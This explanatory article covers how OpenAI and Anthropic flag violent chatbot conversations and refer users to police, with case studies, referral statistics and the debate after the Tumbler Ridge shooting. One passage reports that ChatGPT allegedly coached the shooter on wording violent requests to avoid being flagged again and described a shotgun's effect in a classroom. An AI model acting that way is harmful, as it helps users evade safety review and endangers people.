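# Reporting of users to police over their AI chatbot messages: the cases, the law and the risk of over-reporting

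## How a chatbot conversation reaches the police

Companies that run AI chatbots, including OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude), scan users' messages for signs of planned violence, and their employees sometimes pass what they find to the police. A report that a company makes on its own initiative, without a court order, is called a referral. In 2026, referrals led to arrests in Florida, and OpenAI's failure to make one before a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, led to calls for more referrals. Some people want companies to report sooner. Others would let companies decide under a high threshold, and a third group wants police reports to be rare and checked by someone outside the company.

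### Four routes

Police can read a person's chatbot messages without a referral. How they get the messages matters because a different party makes the decision in each case.

A school or an employer may run monitoring software on the laptops and accounts it provides. The software picks up what a student types into ChatGPT much as it would an email or a web search, and alerts the school, whose staff may then call the police. This can happen without the chatbot maker's knowledge.

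Police can also seek data from the company through legal process, meaning a warrant, subpoena or court order. Under OpenAI's policy for government agencies (OpenAI, 2026), American police need at least a subpoena or similar order for account details, and a search warrant or its equivalent for messages. OpenAI tells the user before it hands over any data, unless the law forbids this or the circumstances are exceptional, such as when a warning could put someone in danger. In an emergency, police can request data without legal process, but they must explain why there is no time for it and how the data would avert a death or serious injury. The rule about telling the user applies only to government demands, so it does not cover referrals that OpenAI makes on its own initiative.

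Police can also find a suspect's chat history when they search a phone or computer, along with texts and photographs. In October 2025 the US Justice Department announced charges against a man it accused of starting the fire that grew into the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles. The evidence from his devices included an image of a burning city that he had generated with ChatGPT. Investigators used the chatbot material to build a case about a fire that had already happened. A referral starts with the conversation instead, and may alert police to a person they had no reason to look at.

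### From flag to referral

OpenAI gave its fullest account of its procedure in *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026). Classifiers (programs that sort text into categories, such as "threat" and "no threat"), blocklists and other automated tools first scan users' messages and behaviour, and flag accounts or conversations that may break the rules on violence. OpenAI says people review these flags because automated systems may pick up a worrying signal without capturing what the user meant.

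Trained staff then read the flagged messages, the conversation around them and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, find a violation of the rules, or pass the case up for a closer look. If they find an offence serious enough for a ban, OpenAI aims to close all of the user's accounts immediately and tries to stop the person from opening new ones. The user can appeal.

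OpenAI decides on bans and police referrals separately, and it does not report most of the users it bans over violence. Only a small share of cases go on to a deeper investigation, in which staff rate the overall risk against structured criteria and consult mental health and behavioural experts when the case is difficult. If they conclude that the user poses an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police. Officers may already have read the report by the time an appeal restores the user's account.

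The Palm Beach County case followed this path. The fullest account is 爱范儿's *第一个被AI报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on the arrest warrant and Florida press reports. A 25-year-old Florida man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, and described waiting for her in her gym's car park with flowers and a gun. OpenAI's software flagged the conversations, its reviewers read them, and the company reported them to the FBI. The FBI passed the records to the county sheriff's office about six days before the arrest. Detectives there compared the chats with text messages the man had sent the woman, judged the threat credible, and arrested him on 29 May 2026.

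The Lee County case moved faster. A woman typed threats to Claude about shooting up a sheriff's office on 26 and 27 September 2026, and deputies arrested her at home before the end of the month. *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026) describes the same sequence at Anthropic, in which an automated system flagged the messages and reviewers then thought them serious enough to alert the police. This account comes from the arrest report. Anthropic had not confirmed it by early October, according to Tech Times' *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026).

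A referral can also lead to an arrest in another country. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes the arrest of a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer whom the authorities accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody. His lawyer denies the accusation and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only what the man had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is right, the investigators could not see what he was responding to.

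The chatbot itself reported nobody in any of these cases. People at OpenAI made the report covered in the Chinese article, so its headline, which translates roughly as "the first person locked up because an AI called the police", is wrong. But software does more of the work than the phrase "human review" can suggest. The reviewers start from what the software has flagged, and OpenAI's listed detection tools include reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem in steps before answering. So a language model may well have processed a conversation before any employee reads it, though the model does not decide whether to call the police.

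OpenAI is also automating some of the milder responses. On 30 October 2026, it announced that ChatGPT would become able to end a chat by itself when the user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone. After several such endings, the company may temporarily pause the account (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*), and neither step involves the police.

### The disclosure of August 2025 and the reaction to it

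Many users learned from an OpenAI blog post, *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), that the company might report them to the police. The post, published on 26 August, is mostly about how ChatGPT treats people in emotional distress. Gizmodo noted that it appeared amid news coverage of violent incidents with reported links to ChatGPT, including a murder-suicide in Connecticut. In the post, OpenAI explained that it routes the conversations of users who are planning to harm others to a small team that can ban accounts. If the reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, the company "may refer it to law enforcement".

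Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* collects many of the angry responses online. Many readers thought that armed officers would make a mental health crisis worse. "Ah yes involve the police," wrote the novelist and musician John Darnielle. "That'll surely help." The software developer Charles McGuinness recalled Edward Snowden's revelations about technology companies' cooperation with US surveillance, and thought it reasonable to suspect that ChatGPT's makers were already forwarding interesting material. Stephen Hardwick, a public defender, worried about defence lawyers, who write about crimes all day, increasingly with AI tools at hand. Al-Sibai added that someone could pose as another person and type threats to get armed police sent to that person's home, a hoax known as swatting. The reporting was also somewhat awkward for OpenAI's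 chief executive, Sam Altman, who had recently argued that conversations with ChatGPT should have the same kind of privacy as those with a therapist, lawyer or doctor.

Not everyone blamed the company. Ari Cohn of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, called the policy a predictable result of the lawsuits and press campaigns that had held OpenAI responsible for what unwell users did. Posts like these are decent evidence of what people objected to, but they cannot show how many ChatGPT users minded or whether any changed what they typed.

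In the same post OpenAI said that it was not, for the time being, referring cases of self-harm to the police because of the "uniquely private nature" of conversations with ChatGPT. Privacy alone does not explain the exception, since a conversation about killing a former girlfriend is just as private. The better explanation is probably that a threat to others endangers someone who is not in the conversation and may not know about the threat. A suicidal user is in the conversation, so the chatbot can at least try to steer them towards help. In the United States ChatGPT points such users to the suicide and crisis line, 988. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may be notified when the software and human reviewers detect signs of acute distress, and in April 2026 OpenAI was planning to let adults name a trusted contact whom it could notify. The critics' point about armed officers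 also supports the exception.

A single case can involve both a threat to someone else and a risk of suicide. The man in the Palm Beach County case told ChatGPT he would shoot the woman and then himself, so a referral to protect her also sent police to someone who had talked of suicide.

### How many reports there are

ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), and more than 1.2 billion by early December, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which cites Bloomberg. OpenAI says it made "over 200" referrals to law enforcement between July and September. That is roughly one for every five million users, based on the billion active users that the company announced for all its products together at the end of July (AFP, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). Whether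 this is too few or too many depends on how many users were really planning violence, which nobody knows.

OpenAI counts government requests separately and sorts them into requests for non-content data (such as a user's name, email address or payment details), requests for content (the messages and files) and emergency requests. The latest figures are on OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, and its earlier half-yearly reports show how quickly the numbers have grown.

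| Requests received by OpenAI | Non-content | Content | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

Requests in both main categories grew about elevenfold in a year and a half. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 146 of the 224 non-content requests and 62 of the 75 content requests, but only one of the ten emergency requests. The table excludes US national security requests because the government allows companies to publish those only in broad ranges.

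OpenAI referred users to the police 200 times in three months, more often than governments asked it for the content of messages in the previous six months. The comparison is rough, because one request can cover several accounts and a referral may lead the police to come back with a warrant. But it suggests that referral has become one of the main ways the police learn what people tell ChatGPT, at least among those that go through the company.

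The same OpenAI page separately lists a much larger number of reports about child sexual abuse material and child endangerment. In the first half of 2026, the company sent 126,597 of these reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for them. US law requires online companies to report apparent child sexual exploitation when they learn of it, whereas the company chooses whether to make a referral over planned violence. The center reviews the reports and sends them on to the police. OpenAI may file several reports about the same user or image, so the number of users reported may be lower than the total.

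Anthropic publishes less about referrals, and its Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026) has no count of those made to the police. The page lists 15,079 child-safety reports for January to June 2026 and 11.4 million accounts banned for violations of every kind. About 398,000 users appealed against a ban, and about 42,000 of them won. In the second half of 2025, the latest period it has reported, Anthropic received 20 government requests for non-content data, two for content and no emergency requests.

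OpenAI gave little detail about the more than 200 law enforcement referrals it reported for the third quarter of 2026. In the same post, dated 30 October 2026, the company claimed that referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to two news stories in support, one of them about the Brazilian farmer. Rijo points out that OpenAI did not reveal which countries or agencies received the reports, how many concerned a threat to a particular person, or how many led to an arrest or a charge. The company gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so readers cannot tell whether referrals have risen. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) adds that OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts it had banned, which would at least show what share of the users it bans over violence it also reports.

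OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, and a new edition every six months after that. The report is to include anonymised examples and "relevant data", but the company has not committed to publishing referrals by country, or even the number of bans. It has also promised to share "meaningful findings", but, as Rijo observes, OpenAI will decide what counts as meaningful.

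## The view that companies should report sooner

People who want companies to report users sooner argue mostly from one case. In June 2025, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user who had been writing about gun violence and decided not to tell the police. Eight months later, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia. Canadian ministers, the province's attorney general and the victims' families have criticised OpenAI for not reporting the user, and some of the company's own employees had wanted to call the police at the time of the ban.

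### The Tumbler Ridge case

Over several days in June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's software flagged the account and passed it to human review. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting. The Standard adds that some of them took the messages as a sign of real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the police. The leaders decided against it, and OpenAI banned the account.

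OpenAI later said the case did not meet its threshold for a referral because it had found no credible or imminent planning, The Republic reported. The company also said an unnecessary police visit can distress a person and their family, according to an April 2026 article in Mother Jones.

On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, shot dead her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, where she killed five students and a staff member before killing herself. The attack wounded 27 others, according to the B.C. government (2026).

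OpenAI began contacting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national force, two days later. Once the shooter's name became public, the company found that she had opened a second ChatGPT account after the ban, which its system for catching returning banned users had missed. OpenAI gave the police that account too. About ten days after the attack, the Journal revealed the staff discussion of June 2025, and the RCMP confirmed that OpenAI had been in touch with its investigators, as The Canadian Press (2026) reported.

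Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, called OpenAI's failure to report "very disturbing" and summoned the company to Ottawa, according to Gadget Review's *Did OpenAI Staff Know About Mass Shooter’s Plans?*. Its representatives met him and the ministers of justice, public safety and culture on 24 February. Two days later OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, O’Leary (2026), wrote to Solomon that under the company's revised protocol "we would refer the account banned in June 2025 to law enforcement". Reviewers could now refer a user who had not specified the target, means and timing of an attack. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks on the thresholds at which the software flags a conversation.

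According to the letter, OpenAI had started refining its criteria with outside experts "several months ago", so at least part of the change came before the shooting. O'Leary does not mention OpenAI trying to apply the looser criteria to accounts it had already banned. Rereading old files would have been a fairly easy way to report sooner, and it might have found this one before February.

Solomon still wanted more detail, and Sean Fraser, the justice minister, threatened to legislate if the companies' safety protocols fell short (Osman, 2026, *The push to regulate chatbots after Tumbler Ridge is raising privacy fears*). In April Sam Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police, writing that an apology was necessary "to recognize the harm and irreversible loss your community has suffered" (Fortune, 2026). David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, agreed that the apology was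 necessary but called it "grossly insufficient" (Fortune, 2026).

The public learned little about what the chats contained until 24 September 2026, when Mother Jones published *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026), based on "significant portions" of the shooter's ChatGPT history. According to the summary in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026), Van Rootselaar told ChatGPT from the second account what had happened to the first, and the chatbot suggested ways of wording violent requests so that it would not happen again. Follman quotes some of its advice: "You can still be twisted. Just be clever about it."

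ChatGPT sometimes refused Van Rootselaar's requests, but she got around the refusals. The two accounts contained graphic images, long fantasies about mass killing and talk of becoming notorious. In one exchange, ChatGPT described how a shotgun would perform in a crowded classroom. On the day of the attack, she asked about the timing of past shootings. A further Mother Jones article in November alleged that ChatGPT had also advised her on 3D-printed weapon accessories (Joveski, 2026, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*).

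The September article does not disclose its sources, as The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) noted. OpenAI declined to answer Follman's questions, including whether its software had ever flagged the second account.

### Why supporters want earlier reports

British Columbia filed its own lawsuit against OpenAI in San Francisco on 21 September. "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy," the province's lawyers wrote, as quoted in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026). Niki Sharma, the attorney general, argued that OpenAI could hardly say it had missed the danger, because the conversation had alarmed the company enough to set off an internal review. Eby had said in February that, from the outside, OpenAI seemed to have "had the opportunity to prevent this horrific loss of life", though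 he added that he was trying hard not to rush to judgement.

One argument for reporting sooner is that a needless referral may frighten a family and waste police time, while a missed one can end in deaths. A leader in threat assessment (the work of judging whether a worrying person may attack, and deciding how to intervene) told Mother Jones that people inside organisations often notice the danger and then "talk themselves out of it", because they dwell on the harm a wrongful report would do. The argument is persuasive for a single user whom reviewers already find alarming, but it weakens as the number of harmless people reported for each dangerous one rises.

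A better argument is probably that nobody else can see the warning. People who carry out mass shootings often reveal their intentions beforehand, which specialists call leakage. When they do it on social media, a classmate or a stranger may notice and call the police, but when they do it in a chatbot conversation, usually only the company can notice. Andrea Ringrose, a threat assessment practitioner in Vancouver, also thinks chatbots can make a vulnerable person more dangerous by validating them and helping them plan, which she calls "facilitated fixation". If she is right, the company has a stronger reason to report than a bystander would, because its product may have added to the danger.

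Supporters also doubt that a ban achieves much without a report. A source in Canadian law enforcement thought OpenAI had been trying "to limit their corporate risk" by cutting ties with a user who could move to another chatbot. Van Rootselaar was able to keep using OpenAI's own chatbot after the ban, from which she could tell that the company was watching, while the police received no information.

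OpenAI had already scanned and read her messages when it decided against a referral, which weakens the usual privacy objection to reporting. Taylor Owen, who advises the Canadian government on online safety, made a similar point to Osman, saying that companies already monitor conversations on terms the public does not know. The objection still has some force, because a referral, unlike a company's own review and ban, can bring armed police to the user's door.

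After the September article, Sharma asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that AI companies would face "a clear line to accountability", according to The Canadian Press's *Parliament to address AI safety* (2026). Fraser's office replied that criminal law already applied to tech companies and pointed to Bill C-34, a digital safety bill then before Parliament.

### Alarm inside OpenAI

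OpenAI's staff also disagreed about cases other than Tumbler Ridge. According to AI Law Wiki (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported on 2 May 2026 that employees had raised alarms about users who had described plans for real violence but whom the company had not reported. Staff had pushed for more than the 15 to 30 referrals that OpenAI typically made in a year, while the legal team had argued for users' privacy, according to Inshorts' summary of the Journal's account, *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*.

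The Journal's number is the best available guide to how often OpenAI used to refer users to the police. If it is right, the rate in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to over 800 referrals a year, was about 27 to 53 times the old one. Growth in ChatGPT's user numbers can explain only a little of that increase. The employees who wanted more referrals seem to have got them. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI now also reports people earlier, because the company does not publish how long a user had been writing about violence before it called the police.

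Earlier reporting also depends on having enough people to read the flagged conversations, because a looser referral threshold would help little if reviewers don't reach a message in time. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the millions of ChatGPT messages it has to review.

Tim Marple worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024 and now co-directs Maiden Labs, a nonprofit that studies AI risks. He sees Tumbler Ridge as an example of what can go wrong when companies regulate themselves instead of being legally required to report violent threats. He told Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, that the only people looking at the companies' safety systems "are the same people who make money from it".

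### What the families allege

The parents of a critically wounded girl sued OpenAI in March 2026, alleging that the company knew the shooter was planning a mass attack (The Associated Press, 2026). Tech Newsday's *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT failed to alert authorities before Tumbler Ridge shooting* quoted a statement from their lawyers saying the family wanted "to learn the whole truth about how and why" the shooting happened. More families sued in April, and on 2 September students, teachers and a principal who had been at the school filed another thirty complaints. *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice* (Dupré, 2026) reported that by late September OpenAI faced 37 lawsuits from people affected by the attack, in addition to the province's.

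The families give a more damaging account of June 2025 than the Journal does, and they present it as fact. The Journal reported that about a dozen employees disagreed and that some wanted to call the police. The complaints say OpenAI's investigations team concluded that the user "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the RCMP. The September complaints add that the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled the recommendation. They say that the team's head, Chris Lehane, or someone reporting up to him made the decision and that Altman ratified it. They make this last claim "on information and belief", which means the plaintiffs believe it but do not know it first-hand.

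Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane had taken part in the decision. He told Bond that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that political and public relations considerations play no part in referrals. His denial does not address whether the investigators had recommended a call. Kwon has also said that the company's judgement in these cases "is not infallible", according to CFJC Today.

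No court had tested any of these claims by late September. The dispute over Lehane affects how much blame OpenAI's leaders deserve more than it affects where to set the reporting threshold. If trained investigators unanimously recommended a referral, better procedures might have been enough for the company to call the police under its old rules. If the staff were split, the rules themselves were probably too strict or too vague to settle the case.

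### Other attacks that followed chats

In April 2025, a gunman killed two people and injured six at Florida State University. According to chat logs obtained by a Tallahassee television station and described in Mother Jones, the accused, Phoenix Ikner, had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts and asked what happens to school shooters in court and when the student union would be busiest. Three minutes before the shooting, he asked how to operate his gun. OpenAI says it learned of the attack later that month, identified an account it believed was his, and gave the information to the police on its own initiative. Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation into the company.

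A month after the Florida attack, a teenage boy in Finland stabbed three 14-year-old girls at his school. The Finnish authorities said he had made hundreds of ChatGPT queries over nearly four months, including some to research stabbing and mass killings. In January 2025, a suicidal military veteran blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas after asking ChatGPT about explosives and how to evade surveillance. OpenAI said the chatbot had given him only publicly available information, along with warnings against illegal activity.

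Prosecutors in Tampa have also quoted a double-murder suspect's question to ChatGPT about putting a human body in a dumpster, according to Particle News' *OpenAI Faces New Scrutiny Over Missed Police Alerts*. This question is weaker evidence that companies should report sooner, because a person might ask it only after a killing.

These cases make it plausible that some attackers leave warnings in their chats, but they are weaker evidence for lowering the threshold for referring users to police. Tumbler Ridge is the only one of these attacks in which company staff are known to have read the messages beforehand. At Florida State, OpenAI connected the account with the suspect only after the shooting, so a lower threshold for reviewers would have changed nothing unless the software had also flagged him. Many of his questions would have been hard to flag individually, because plenty of students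 ask things like when the student union is busy.

AI companies also see little of some conversations. One threat assessment leader told Mother Jones about half a dozen recent cases involving chatbots, most of them about possible violence in corporate workplaces. OpenAI sells business accounts under terms that largely prevent it from reading what employees type, and more than nine million people had such accounts in April 2026. OpenAI reserves the right to monitor these accounts for safety, but a senior figure in the industry doubted that AI companies would be keen to do so.

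### What reviewers could see in June 2025

OpenAI has refused to give British Columbia the shooter's chat history, so outsiders have to judge the June 2025 decision from others' conflicting descriptions of the messages. The Journal reported "scenarios" of gun violence. According to one of the April lawsuits, the software flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning", which sounds worse but may only be the name of a broad category. Sharma (2026) referred in an official statement to "explicit, flagged threats". OpenAI says it saw no credible and imminent planning. These differences matter because a person can describe a shooting in detail without saying that she means to carry one out.

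Follman's article does not settle whether the company should have reported the user sooner, because the reviewers saw only the chats from the first account. The advice about avoiding another flag and the questions on the day of the attack came after the ban. This is easy to forget when reading the chats from both accounts together.

The later chats do support a different criticism, that OpenAI's failure to find the second account may have been a worse mistake than its decision about the first one. After OpenAI banned the user over violence, the user came back, told the chatbot about the ban and went on writing about mass killing. A reviewer who knew all of that would have had much stronger grounds for a referral than anyone had in June.

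An attack eight months away is not imminent in any ordinary sense, so OpenAI's leaders were right in June 2025 that the threat failed that half of their test, even if they misjudged its credibility. People who think OpenAI should have reported her then are therefore objecting to the requirement that the danger be imminent. OpenAI may partly accept this objection. Its revised criteria still include the word "imminent", but it says the same account would now qualify, which stretches the word well beyond its usual meaning.

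### What the police could have done

The police already knew a good deal about Van Rootselaar. She had a history of suicidal thoughts, involuntary hospitalisation and drug abuse, and she had engaged heavily with violent and extremist material online. In 2023 officers went to her home after she started a fire while on hallucinogenic mushrooms. At one point the police took guns from the house and later returned them, although the authorities say she did not use those guns in the attack.

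A supporter of earlier reporting can treat this as a reason to contact the police. OpenAI had the violent messages but did not know about the hospital stay, the fire or the guns. The police knew about her past but had not seen the messages. Investigations after mass shootings often find that a relative, a teacher and a colleague each knew something, but nobody combined what they knew. A referral might have led a threat assessment team to speak to her family and doctors, check whether she had access to a weapon, and arrange treatment or monitoring. None of this would have required an arrest or a criminal charge.

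The same history can also raise doubts about whether a referral would have helped. The authorities had already seen several alarming signs and intervened more than once, but the attack still happened. After a referral, officers might have visited, found no crime and closed the file. Michael German, a former FBI agent and civil liberties advocate, told Mother Jones that monitoring of this kind "produces lots of false alarms", and that in many cases the police received a report and did not respond appropriately. He also thinks the companies should be liable if their products encourage people to do harm.

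The Palm Beach County case is of limited help here because detectives had a named woman to protect and could compare the man's chats with his own text messages. None of the public descriptions of Van Rootselaar's June 2025 messages mentions a named target, though the families say the investigators saw a threat to "real people".

When OpenAI asked the American court to dismiss dozens of the families' claims, it argued that the case belonged in British Columbia because it involved local police, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools. OpenAI was arguing about where to hold the trial, but people working in those areas might also have prevented the attack. The province's lawyers were careful to write that one call "could have" prevented it. That seems right, though the evidence does not show that a call would have done so.

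### Hindsight

Reviewers judged the June 2025 account without today's knowledge of what its owner did, and it was one of many that the software flagged. OpenAI points out that people write about violence in fictional, historical, political and personal ways, and most of them presumably never attack anyone. Judging whether her messages stood out would require comparing them with the other files that reviewers weighed that month, including those of people who went on to hurt nobody. OpenAI has not released that comparison.

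The best answer to the charge of hindsight is that some employees wanted to call the police in June 2025, before anyone had died. They read the messages as a sign of real violence, and they were right. But the public does not know how often the same people urged a referral for someone who turned out to be harmless. The Journal's report in May suggests that staff pushed for more referrals in general. If they would have reported a large share of the users they reviewed for violent messages, the fact that Van Rootselaar was among them is weaker evidence of good judgment. Journalists and lawyers also have far more reason to uncover the argument about a user who killed eight people than the arguments about other users.

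OpenAI's statement that it would refer the account today has a similar weakness. O'Leary wrote it sixteen days after the shooting, to ministers who were demanding changes, and nobody at the company could have assessed the account without knowing the outcome. A fairer check would be to mix the file in with others from the same month, remove the names, and have reviewers who do not know the case apply the new criteria to all of them. If they referred three other users along with her, meeting the ministers' demand would seem to do little harm, but if they referred three hundred, it would mean sending the police to a great many people who had only written something disturbing.

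## The view that companies should decide under a high threshold

OpenAI tries to avoid needless police visits by letting its own staff decide whether to report a user, under a threshold that few flagged conversations reach. On this view, the company should call the police only when someone seems to be in credible and imminent danger. It should handle everything else itself, by refusing requests, closing accounts or pointing the user to help. Anthropic appears to take a similar approach, though it has published less about how it decides.

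### The case for a high threshold

In its April 2026 post, OpenAI says it assumes the best of its users. This assumption has some basis. Some people turn to ChatGPT after a shooting in the news because they are frightened or angry, and others are writing thrillers or history essays. If companies set the threshold low enough to catch everyone who writes something alarming, they would also catch many of these people.

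The company can also read the whole conversation before it decides. OpenAI points out that one message may look harmless while a long conversation, or several conversations together, suggests something more worrying. Context must also make some messages less worrying. A reviewer who scrolls up may find that a horrible sentence belongs to a screenplay the user has been drafting for a week, which a police officer who receives only a few pages of extracts cannot check.

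Reading so much of someone's private writing is itself a harm. In the Pulitzer Center article on OpenAI's reviewers, a woman called Sarah remembers feeling as though she read people's diaries for a living. OpenAI says its reviewers work under confidentiality rules and have limited access to user data. But once the company sends a user's messages to the police, it no longer controls who reads them.

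A company that doesn't call the police still has other options. Since July 2026, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence, Constantin reports, and it is working on a similar alert for paused accounts. It also announced in October that ChatGPT would give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, including how the attackers got their weapons. If a user's recent chats contain warning signs, ChatGPT will be more careful with information the user could misuse, according to Bot Mutiny.

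Apart from the alerts to parents, these measures reach only the user. If a company bans a man who has talked about waiting outside his former girlfriend's gym with a gun, she gets no warning. That is a good reason to keep some referrals, even for someone who thinks most would do more harm than good.

The Social Science Research Council's *Between 988 and 911* summarises a report that develops this position into a general framework. The title refers to the American numbers for the crisis line and the emergency services. The report addresses the problem that a chatbot company may see signs of violent planning before anyone has made a public threat, and even before the user has clearly broken a law. Under the framework, companies would refer a user, after human review, when a threat of serious violence is credible, specific and imminent. They would use discretion with messages that are worrying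 but not clearly illegal, and the crisis line could help some users in distress.

The word "specific" makes this framework stricter than OpenAI's current policy, at least on paper.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic say about when they report

OpenAI's and Anthropic's published standards sound alike but cover different situations. Al-Sibai quotes OpenAI's wording from August 2025, and Dellinger quotes Anthropic's support page.

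| Rule | What it covers | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2025 | Referrals | An "imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | Referrals | An "imminent and credible risk of harm to others" |
| OpenAI, January 2026 | Government requests made without legal process | An emergency in which OpenAI believes, in good faith, that a person could die or be seriously hurt |
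| Anthropic, support page | Exception to the rule that governments need legal process | A belief that an emergency may lead to imminent physical harm or death, and that prompt disclosure may avert it |

OpenAI changed the wording of its standard for referrals between 2025 and 2026 in ways that could matter. In 2025 the company said it "may" refer a case, while in 2026 it said it notifies the police when a case meets the standard. "Threat", which usually means something a user has written, became "risk", which is a reviewer's estimate of what the user might do. The 2026 sentence also adds "credible" and drops "serious", although OpenAI says elsewhere in the post that only signs of potentially serious harm lead to the in-depth investigation.

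OpenAI's policy on government requests mentions danger to "a person", which would include the user, while the referral standard covers only harm to other people. The police could therefore ask for the messages of someone they believed to be suicidal, and OpenAI could hand them over in an emergency, even though it said in 2025 that it was not reporting such users itself.

Anthropic's page says when the company may disclose data without a court order. It doesn't commit Anthropic to calling the police whenever those conditions are met. It also doesn't explain how reviewers decide that a user's words amount to a dangerous emergency, so users learn very little about what would count as one. Dellinger infers that the exception covered the Lee County referral, which is plausible.

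### How OpenAI loosened its criteria

In June 2025, OpenAI's reviewers looked for what O'Leary later called "credible and imminent planning". A plan usually has a target, a means and a time. Under the revised criteria, a user can qualify for a referral without discussing any of these with ChatGPT.

OpenAI made the change with advice from specialists in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. The April post words the new rule very cautiously, saying there "may still be potential risk" when a user has left out the details.

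The change is sensible because details such as the victim, the weapon and the time are useful evidence, but a rule that required all of them would miss some dangerous people and still flag some harmless ones. Someone who asks which shotgun is easiest to reload may have chosen a target weeks ago without telling the chatbot, while a crime novelist may supply every detail.

One advantage of the old approach was that two people reading the same chat would probably agree on whether it named a target, and an outsider could check their answer. They may disagree much more about whether a chat that names no target and states no plan still shows an imminent risk. OpenAI's more flexible criteria therefore make it harder for anyone to tell whether its reviewers apply them consistently.

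Loosening the criteria seems to have led to more referrals, which rose from a few dozen a year at most to over 200 in a quarter. But the best-documented referral would probably have met the stricter criteria too.

### The Palm Beach County case

The man in the Palm Beach County case was a financial analyst at Goldman Sachs's West Palm Beach office. His girlfriend of six months broke up with him by phone in March 2026 because she was afraid of how he would react in person, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese article that relays USA Today's reporting on the court records.

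He began to confide in ChatGPT, at first about the break-up, her hobbies, the places she often went, his jealousy of other men and his hope of getting her back. Soon he was writing about raping and murdering her and then killing himself. Reviewers later read his plan to wait for her at the gym with flowers and shoot her if she refused to take him back. He also threatened her family. 爱范儿 adds that in some of the chats he told ChatGPT she didn't yet know about the threats.

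He also told ChatGPT that he had bought rifles, handguns and shotguns and had sent the woman pictures of them, according to *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026), a Korean report that draws on Futurism. His lawyer later said that he owned no guns.

After OpenAI's report to the FBI, federal agents gave the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office two months of his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. An officer who read the file thought it went beyond vague venting and showed signs of repeated rehearsal and planning.

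Deputies then checked on the woman, a 21-year-old who lived in Lake Worth Beach. She described him as erratic, jealous and controlling, and said he had kept contacting her by phone, text and social media. He had repeatedly questioned her about another man's comment on one of her TikTok videos. She had tried to block him, but he kept calling and texting from temporary numbers generated by apps. She had saved many screenshots of his messages, some of them sexual, insulting or threatening.

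Detectives compared the screenshots with the chats and found the same pattern of behaviour in both. They concluded that the threat was credible and arrested him on 29 May. He spent two days in jail before his release on $100,000 bail. Goldman Sachs dismissed him in June after learning of the accusations.

Prosecutors charged him with aggravated stalking, making written threats to kill, and unlawfully using a communications device, three felonies that together carried up to 25 years in prison. On 13 August he pleaded guilty to all three under a deal that spared him prison. The judge sentenced him to eight years' probation and two years of electronic monitoring but withheld adjudication, which in Florida allows a defendant to be sentenced without a formal conviction.

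Lopez (2026) writes in *Young Man in Palm Beach Sentenced for Using ChatGPT* that the man used the chatbot to plan a kidnapping, a sexual assault and a murder, but the charges were narrower. A local headline, Colton's *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case* (2026), is closer to what he admitted in court.

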